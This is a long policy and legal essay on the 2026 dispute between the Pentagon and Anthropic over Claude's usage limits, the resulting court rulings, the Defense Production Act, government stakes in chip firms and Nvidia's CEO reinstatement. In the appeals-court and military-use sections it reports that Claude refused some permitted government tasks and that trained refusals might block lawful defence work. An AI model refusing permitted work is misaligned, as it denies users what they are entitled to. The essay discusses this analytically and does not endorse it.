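Three months before the export order, the Pentagon, acting as a customer, ordered Anthropic's models removed from its systems. American law gives the government wide freedom in that role. In Perkins v. Lukens Steel (1940), steel makers challenged the minimum wages that the Labor Secretary had set for federal suppliers. The Supreme Court rejected their challenge, reasoning that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms.

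That freedom has limits. Congress requires agencies to hold competitions for most contracts. An agency that wants to bar a company from federal work normally has to give it notice and consider its response, and may bar it only to protect the government, not to punish the company. Officials also may not drop a supplier for criticising them. Keen Umbehr, who hauled rubbish for a Kansas county, lost his contract after criticising its commissioners in newspaper columns. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors like him, though judges must weigh the speech against the government's needs as a customer.

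Under these rules the Pentagon could insist that Anthropic allow every lawful use of Claude, and could buy elsewhere when the company refused. Even the judge who ruled against the Pentagon accepted this in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The lawsuits concern the government's other actions.

### Two statutes against sabotage

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress drafted the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, when senators worried that military computer systems depended on parts from all over the world. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in 2018, the year after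 officials told civilian agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

| | Defence statute (§ 3252) | 2018 act (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
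| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies use |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Hearing for the supplier | The statute provides none | Before the decision, or afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| Court | A federal trial court heard Anthropic's case | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

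Both statutes let the Pentagon stop buying a supplier's products and bar Pentagon contractors from using them in work for the department. The defence statute gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies or over what those contractors buy for their other business. It also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures officials considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment.

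### Two limits and a deadline

In the Northern District of California lawsuit, the two sides agreed on most of the history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 they allowed many other uses, including offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

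In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a clause, so the demand itself was not specific to Anthropic.

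Dario Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Engineers can test Claude's reliability, but whether surveillance law is out of date is a political question that Congress would normally answer.

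Both sides argued in the press, but their private emails stayed polite. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

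At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic. He called the decision final and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

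Afterwards, on Monday 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo analysing the risk the company posed. Hegseth signed the formal designations the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of them, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Other agencies had already begun to cut ties. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its shared AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, according to Mondaq.

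More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government did not rebut the estimate. The agreement at the centre of the dispute was worth at most about $100 million a year, so the estimated loss was at least 20 times as large.

### The California rulings

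Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under the 2018 act. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco handled the challenges to the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under the defence statute.

On 26 March Lin blocked all three while the case continued. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* begins with the competing claims about who should decide which tasks an AI tool can perform safely. Lin thought the government's measures did not match its stated concern. According to the Associated Press (2026), she wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude".

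By August the judge had the government's full file, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

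Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its contract terms, asked for a role in approving operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The complaint about the press is direct evidence that officials were reacting to speech, but the memo lists the contract terms first, which suggests that officials had mixed motives.

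Under the test Lin applied, mixed motives can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the government, and its evidence was weak. Nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic in the government's two years of work with it. Hegseth first raised the idea after the dispute had become public, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin also held that the measures went far beyond a customer's decision to end a contract, so the test for contractors, which is more lenient toward the government, did not apply. She would have reached the same result under that test.

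The due-process claim concerned whether the government should have given Anthropic a hearing before acting. Damage to a company's reputation does not by itself entitle it to one. The company must also lose some legal right or status, a combination lawyers call "stigma-plus". Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both, because the government had labelled it a threat to national security and barred it from competing for federal work. Officials should therefore have given the company a hearing first, unless they had an urgent reason to act.

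Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin saw no principled reason to give an American company less protection.

An earlier hearing could have corrected a serious mistake. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's staff swore that they cannot reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government had run and tested these models itself, yet it offered no evidence to the contrary. It later told the court that real-time access was not its true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

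Lin also found that the designation violated the defence statute, because a company that openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary planning covert sabotage. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. The risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, although the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

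The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. Lin concluded that the stated reasons for the designation appeared to be pretexts. She also ruled against eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, that had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers because it had barely argued the point. Lin's order also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

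### The D.C. Circuit's reliability argument

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers later developments in the case.

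On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, began his argument with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. For example, Claude refuses to help make biological weapons. Anthropic also trains it on a written "constitution" of values.

Katsas then pointed out that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, and that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build its contractual limits into a later model, and that a defence system relying on Claude might then "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply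 Chain Risk Designation*.

The incidents behind this argument look less serious in the California record. The refusals that the government kept citing there happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military incident, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude to a software vendor, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

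The legal question was whether adding a safety restriction counts as "manipulating" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation must involve bad intent because the statute lists it alongside sabotage and malicious functions. Katsas accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the statute's application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

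The wording gives him some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But every software maker decides what its product will refuse to do. If those decisions count as manipulation, the definition covers ordinary design, and the only remaining limit is the requirement that an exclusion be necessary.

The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two. They thought the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. They also thought the matter was urgent enough to postpone the hearing, since the war with Iran began within days.

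Urgency can justify postponing a hearing, but the later hearing must still be genuine. On 4 June, three months after the designation, Anthropic reported that it had received the Pentagon's decision on its request for reconsideration. The decision left the designation unchanged. Hegseth had publicly called the matter final before the process began, so the opportunity to respond was less meaningful than the majority supposed.

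Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer raised the same concern, using the examples of a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection and a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. The logistics example is weak because the 2018 act covers information technology. The cloud example is stronger because nothing in the majority's definition of manipulation obviously excludes it.

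### How both rulings can stand

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | President's order, ban on contractors, designation under the defence statute | Designation under the 2018 act |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, it was not an adversary | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did officials act? | To punish public criticism | Because it refused a contract term |
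| Was it lawful to hear the company afterwards? | No, nothing was urgent | Yes, given the war |
| Had officials dealt properly with milder measures? | No | Yes |

The rulings on the statutes are compatible because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. They may differ because Lin was judging a government-wide ban and an order about contractors' private business, which look more like punishment than removing Claude from the Pentagon's own systems does. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same public threats, so it would be odd if only one of them punished speech. Lin's test also required the government to prove that it would have acted without the speech, which it could not do. Her account of motive is more convincing because she examined the memo, the posts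 and the timing in detail.

The two courts disagree about urgency. Michael's email about being "very close" to a deal is a problem for both accounts of what officials feared. As Lin noted, it is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It fits the majority's view that the dispute was over a contract term, but it also suggests that signing a deal would have removed the danger.

The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clauses may have to identify and report their use of Anthropic's products in government work, and remove the products if told to. Lin's ruling still blocks the ban on private dealings, the designation under the defence statute and, for the agencies she enjoined, enforcement of the president's order. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic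 FASCSA Designation* (FASCSA is the 2018 act) advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement.

Anthropic's petition for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending on 20 November. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse's forecast is more hopeful because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction has been on hold since the spring because both sides asked to wait for the D.C. Circuit. National Law Review reported on 12 October that nothing had happened there since Lin's permanent injunction.

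### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case is strongest on accountability. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress controls their money, while nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, commanders would have to remember which model they could use against which target, and a company could change its rules at will. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority put the point in constitutional terms, writing that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks.

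Commanders also have little time to consult a supplier. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, since the alternative was a flat ban, but an officer under attack would have to ask a company for permission to fire.

Limits trained into a model carry a further risk. When a contract forbids something, the system still works and lawyers can argue afterwards, but a trained refusal takes effect at once and might also block a permitted task that resembles a forbidden one. For example, a ship's defences might use an AI model to identify incoming missiles and fire at them faster than a sailor could. A model trained to avoid autonomous killing might delay firing, even though nobody at Anthropic intended it to. The America First Policy Institute's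 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic points out that on Pentagon systems the two limits were only contract terms. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. The Pentagon tested each model on realistic tasks before using it and controlled when to install a new one. Testing could still miss a hidden refusal, because no test covers every situation in a war. But as Lin observed, that is true of any opaque AI model, including those that replaced Claude.

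Anthropic also says it never wanted to run military operations. Amodei wrote in his 26 February statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Makers of dangerous equipment routinely tell buyers what it cannot safely do. A manufacturer that believes its product will fail in a certain use would be reckless to sign a contract promising that it will work.

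The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide how to fight. An elected government should make that choice, within the law, and a company that objects can decline to sell. But that principle also protects the company's choice, so it cannot justify punishing a company for declining. The Pentagon's worry about reliability is reasonable for future models, since Anthropic openly trains values into Claude, but much less so for models the Pentagon had already tested.

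The Pentagon could also replace Claude. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers were available. MeriTalk, citing Michael, reported that by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology with little disruption, and that OpenAI's and Google's models were taking over on classified networks. The department would have had a more serious grievance if every leading developer had insisted on the same limits, because refusing those limits would have left it without the technology.

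### If the contract had simply lapsed

If Anthropic had kept both limits and the Pentagon had let the two-year agreement expire in July 2027, officials would have bought from the company's competitors without mentioning national security.

If the Pentagon had declined to renew Anthropic's contract, the company would have had almost no legal complaint, since a supplier has no general right to a renewal. Anthropic would have kept its reputation and its right to compete for other federal work, so there would have been no "stigma-plus" injury requiring a hearing. The Pentagon would not have needed either supply-chain statute. Anthropic would have lost at most about $100 million a year.

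The First Amendment would still have applied, as it did to Umbehr, so Anthropic could have sued if officials had dropped the company because they disliked an essay by Amodei. But Anthropic would probably have lost. Judges would have used the more lenient test for contractors, and the Pentagon could have pointed to a clause that it required of every AI supplier and shown that it would have made the same decision if Amodei had published nothing.

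Anthropic's lawyer accepted before the D.C. Circuit that the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, contrasted the ordinary ways of phasing out a supplier with the rarely used 2018 act.

The Pentagon's best reply is that letting the contract lapse would have left Claude inside products that other contractors build for the military. That is a real gap, although Michael did not mention it in his memo. The Pentagon could have closed much of it with a contract clause barring contractors from using Claude in weapons or classified systems. Such a clause would still be a purchasing term, because it would cover only work the Pentagon pays for.

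The measures become harder to call purchasing decisions as they spread. A president can coordinate what agencies buy, but a fear that Claude might fail in combat does not justify removing it from the agency that oversees housing finance, which dropped it on 27 February. An order about contractors' private business has nothing to do with government purchasing. Just Security argued in August that officials have stretched a power too far when the consequences exceed the risk that the statute addresses. By that standard, a lapsed contract and a clause covering Pentagon work are ordinary leverage, but the measures of 27 February were coercion.

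Even ordinary purchasing power can change what a developer is willing to sell. Anthropic could afford to lose $100 million a year, and it kept its limits. A small company that depended on defence work might have dropped similar limits to keep the contract, and it would have had no grounds to sue.

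## Compelled production, state shareholdings and influence over management

A customer normally cannot force a company to sell. Hegseth raised the possibility of compulsion with Anthropic in February 2026 when he mentioned the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War. A government can also take shares in a company, claim part of its revenue or help decide who runs it.

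### The working parts of the Act

Congress let four of the Act's seven original titles expire in 1953, including the one that let the government requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The government therefore cannot use the Act to confiscate an AI company, but the Act still gives it considerable power over such companies.

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the compulsory powers. The president can require a company to perform government contracts ahead of all its other work. These priority orders are routine in defence purchasing, including for software, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats their legality as settled. An AI developer that received one would have to serve the government before other customers, but it would supply its usual product and the government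 would pay for it.

The president can also make a company accept a contract it does not want if it is able to fulfil it, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks defence requires. The government used these powers to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

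Before controlling how a material reaches the civilian market, a president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in a less disruptive way. That finding would be awkward to make for an AI model, because serving one customer does not use the model up, but easier for the computing power that runs it. An order reserving some of a developer's chips for the Pentagon might therefore be easier to defend than one covering the model itself.

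Title III, the financial part of the Act, covers loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in funding under the Act for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Subsidies can also lead to state ownership, as in July 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in the rare earths miner MP Materials and became its largest shareholder.

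Title VII lets the government demand reports and inspect records and property to help it administer the Act. It also lets competitors make voluntary agreements with the government and gives them some protection from antitrust suits. Trump invoked that provision for missile and munitions makers in 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could use a similar agreement to share details of attacks on their models.

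### Reporting training runs

President Biden applied the information power to AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers had to report to the Commerce Department any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, along with who held its weights, how they protected the weights from theft and how the model did in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports, but never finished the rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

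The order required companies to report training, but not to get permission to train or release a model. It was therefore close to pure oversight, with a published threshold and the same duty for every developer above it. Republicans called it overreach, and their legal objection had some merit. Congress wrote the information power so that the government could understand the industries that supply its defence, and a chatbot's safety tests are not closely related to that purpose. Supporters could answer that the government cannot plan for military uses of AI, or defend against them, without knowing what exists.

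Rozenshtein notes that the 2023 order makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. A modest use of an old power can make a much harsher use easier to defend, even after a later president has revoked the original order.

### What Hegseth could have compelled

Anthropic faced the harsher kind of threat. At a meeting on 24 February, officials said they could invoke the Act to use Claude without the company's agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some experts thought such a use would be unprecedented. By the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the idea and chosen the supply-chain-risk designation instead, according to Lawfare. No court has therefore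 ruled on such a use, and its legality depends on exactly what the government asks for.

The easiest demand would have been to remove Anthropic's two contractual limits and leave the model unchanged. The government could argue that it wanted the same Claude on different conditions, and the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that it sells Claude to nobody on those terms, so the government was demanding a new product.

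The Commerce Department's regulations help Anthropic a little. A company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the department can override both defences. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right for a demand about terms alone, although the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes.

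Closed developers do not normally sell their models' weights, so a government order for a copy would look like an order for a product the company does not offer. The government could also keep using the weights after the contract ended. Such an order comes close to the requisitioning that Congress let lapse in 1953. The government might rely on its power to inspect property under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, but inspecting a model to understand the industry is different from running it on military missions.

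A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its refusals would be the hardest to defend. The government has a textual argument, because the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to help unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused to give the government an authority that Congress had not conferred. That case arose under a much older and vaguer law, so the precedent is only suggestive. Anthropic could also have argued that training choices are a form of expression and that the government was compelling it to express values it rejects, though courts have not settled that question.

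Removing safeguards for a security test is a much smaller matter, since developers already voluntarily give testers models without them. If a developer refused, the information power would be a more natural basis for an order than Title I, because testers need to learn about the model, not deploy it.

Wilful violation of Title I carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison, far less than the penalties for breaking export law. Rozenshtein reports Charlie Bullock's view that a company would still probably comply under protest and ask a judge for a quick order suspending the demand. Hegseth's threat could work even if he lost that case. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get a result through consultation merely because the power might be available.

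Rozenshtein also pointed out that the government's position was contradictory, since an order under the Act makes sense only if the military needs Claude, and a supply-chain designation only if Claude is too dangerous to keep. The two can be partly reconciled, because a valuable product can have an unreliable maker, but that would be a reason to take a copy the maker could not alter or to change supplier. Presenting both threats as alternatives to signing a clause suggests that officials were choosing whichever would get the signature, using the threats as leverage rather than as protection against a defined hazard.

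### The Act's legal status

The Act has always had an expiry date. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and it lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. The latest extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In early December the Act was still in force but due to expire within days, and there was no public sign of a further extension.

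Parts of the Act would survive a lapse. During the 2025 gap, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, but they could arguably still place priority orders under contracts they had already signed, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The section that shields companies from liability for obeying an order never expires, and neither does the government's power to review foreign takeovers, which is also in the Act.

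A House bill, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use the priority power only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. These limits would protect a company in Anthropic's position less than they seem to, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves. A clause confining Title I to products a company already sells, on its ordinary terms, would settle the question left open in February of whether the government can use Title I to demand other products or terms.

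In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for stretching the meaning of national defense to subsidise favoured industries. The record supports this criticism, with subsidies going to clean energy under Biden and natural gas under Trump. It is weaker evidence about compulsion, because the threat to use Title I to force unwilling AI developers has not been carried out.

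### Shares, vetoes and a cut of sales

In 2025 the Trump administration obtained three kinds of interest in technology and industrial companies. The terms below come from announcements by the companies and the administration.

| Arrangement | Terms | Security reason offered | Control gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, August 2025 | $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the shares, and an option on another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories | Keeping advanced chip production in the United States | No board seat; the government votes with the board, with limited exceptions |
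| US Steel, June 2025 | One golden share, as a condition of the takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel | Protecting domestic steel supply under a foreign owner | One director, and a veto over moving the headquarters, closing plants and cutting promised investment |
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2025 | 15 per cent of revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences | Officials had restricted the chips because they might help China's military | Money, with no vote or veto |

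The terms of the Intel purchase look passive. The government paid with grants already promised to Intel under earlier programmes, and the option discourages Intel from selling its factories, which relates directly to the stated reason for the purchase. But two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan met Trump, kept his job and agreed to the deal. Trump later told reporters that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and had ended up giving the country $10 billion. If Trump's account is accurate, he used a security concern about one person as leverage to obtain shares, which shows that a government can influence a board without voting rights.

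The golden share gives the government much more formal power, and the government paid nothing for it. The government obtained it through its review of foreign takeovers, after Biden had blocked the sale of US Steel on security grounds. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. According to The Wall Street Journal, Lutnick told the company that the government would use its rights to prevent this. US Steel reversed the decision. The government had a reasonable interest in the country's total steel capacity, but it is less obvious that national security depended on which American plant processed the steel. The promise to keep the plant open also had some value to local voters.

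The chip payments have the weakest connection to security. In April 2025 the government restricted Nvidia's H20 chip because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A payment to the Treasury does not make the chip less useful in one. Officials later argued that the H20 was too old to matter and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a reason to allow the sales, but it does not explain the 15 per cent payment.

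The legal basis was also doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 export act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. When Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the stronger H200 chip, he set the government's share at 25 per cent. In January 2026 he turned the charge into a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which avoids a direct tax on exports. The government gained a financial reason to approve licences that its security officials might want to refuse, but no say over either company's management.

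The proposal that most directly involves a frontier developer is a government shareholding in OpenAI, which the company and the administration were discussing in July 2026, according to Quartz. No terms have been settled. Passive shares would give the public part of the profits and leave OpenAI's managers in charge, while a golden share could extend to release dates or safety rules. Even passive shares would create a conflict of interest that the government's Intel shares do not, because the same government tests the models of OpenAI and its competitors and helps choose who may use them first. A government that profits when one developer does well should not also decide in private how long the others must wait. It could reduce the conflict by putting the shares in a fund that officials responsible for testing and licensing can't direct.

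### Who runs Nvidia

Nvidia supplies most of the chips AI developers depend on, so its management matters to all of them. On 11 November 2026 its board accepted the resignation of Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive. Reports had described a relationship between Huang and a businesswoman whom US intelligence suspected of working for China. The Chinese government denied that she was a spy, Huang disputes the allegation, and the Justice Department said at the time that it had reached no conclusion.

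On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 22 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him. IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call* distinguishes the vote, which a regulatory filing records, from the reports about how it came about. Nvidia said that the board had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" and, based on that input, was confident that Huang posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026) notes in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the company did not name the officials or disclose what they told the directors.

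Trump has also acknowledged his involvement, telling CNBC "I convinced them", according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. He said the directors had asked for assurances on security and the government had provided these, "at least with everything we know". His communications director said Trump had been "totally involved". Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that he dialled into a board meeting, but Trump did not confirm this.

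CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, the fullest account of the negotiations, relies mostly on anonymous sources. It reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with directors and their lawyers that weekend. Callers told the board that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not see his return as a problem. The directors wanted the attorney general, Todd Blanche, to confirm personally that Huang was not a target, and Blanche was willing. The director of national intelligence had already reviewed the intelligence on the relationship.

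Whether Trump changed the outcome is less certain than he suggests. CBS News also reported that the board had privately signalled before the weekend that it was serious about bringing Huang back. Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, and technology executives including Elon Musk were lobbying for his return. The shares rose about 34 per cent by midday after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). The directors had ample commercial reason to reverse their decision. The public record does not show that anyone threatened Nvidia or promised it favourable treatment.

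The board sensibly asked the government about the security risk, since only the government could see the intelligence. But the answer came through a president who had already decided what he wanted. When a reporter asked whether the slide in Nvidia's shares had affected his efforts, Trump replied "Probably so", though he said the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*). An adviser who cares about the share price may still judge the intelligence correctly, but outsiders cannot check. The assurances also came before the board's own committee had finished investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang.

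The assurances were valuable because the same government regulates Nvidia. The Commerce Department enforces the chip controls, and the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining whether the company had misled investors. The day after the reinstatement, Blanche rejected calls to investigate Huang over the relationship and said he had no reason to call Nvidia "anything but a good corporate citizen", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity* (2026). Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had complied with export controls, PBS News reported. Enforcement officials may well treat the company fairly, but they now have to do so after the president has publicly vouched for its chief executive.

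The Los Angeles Times compared the episode with the Obama administration's removal of General Motors' chief executive and its part in finding a new one for the insurer AIG. Both companies were then relying on federal rescue money. A government that rescues a company can attach conditions openly, and those conditions end when the company repays the money. Nvidia had received no rescue money, and the government held no seat on its board.

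When Nvidia announced Huang's return, it said its board had recently formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and security risks, according to Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*. The company was also looking for a chief compliance officer. Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal had damaged the board's credibility (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026). Whether the new committee can restore that credibility will depend on its willingness to reach a conclusion the White House dislikes.

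### The case for state control of frontier AI

All these powers leave private owners in place. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted that the US government would not need to take over AI laboratories outright, but would add policy levers one at a time as models became more important to national security. The events of 2026 fit the prediction quite well, although the levers came from rival departments and there is little evidence of a common plan.

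The best-known argument for going further comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the companies joining more or less voluntarily, in an arrangement closer to a defence contractor's relationship with the Pentagon than to confiscation. A reader can accept some of his premises without the others.

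He begins with the claim that AI far more capable than people would decide wars. The hacking results of 2026 make this easier to believe than when he wrote, but they concern one kind of military power. If the premise holds only for certain abilities, a government could control those and leave the rest of the industry alone.

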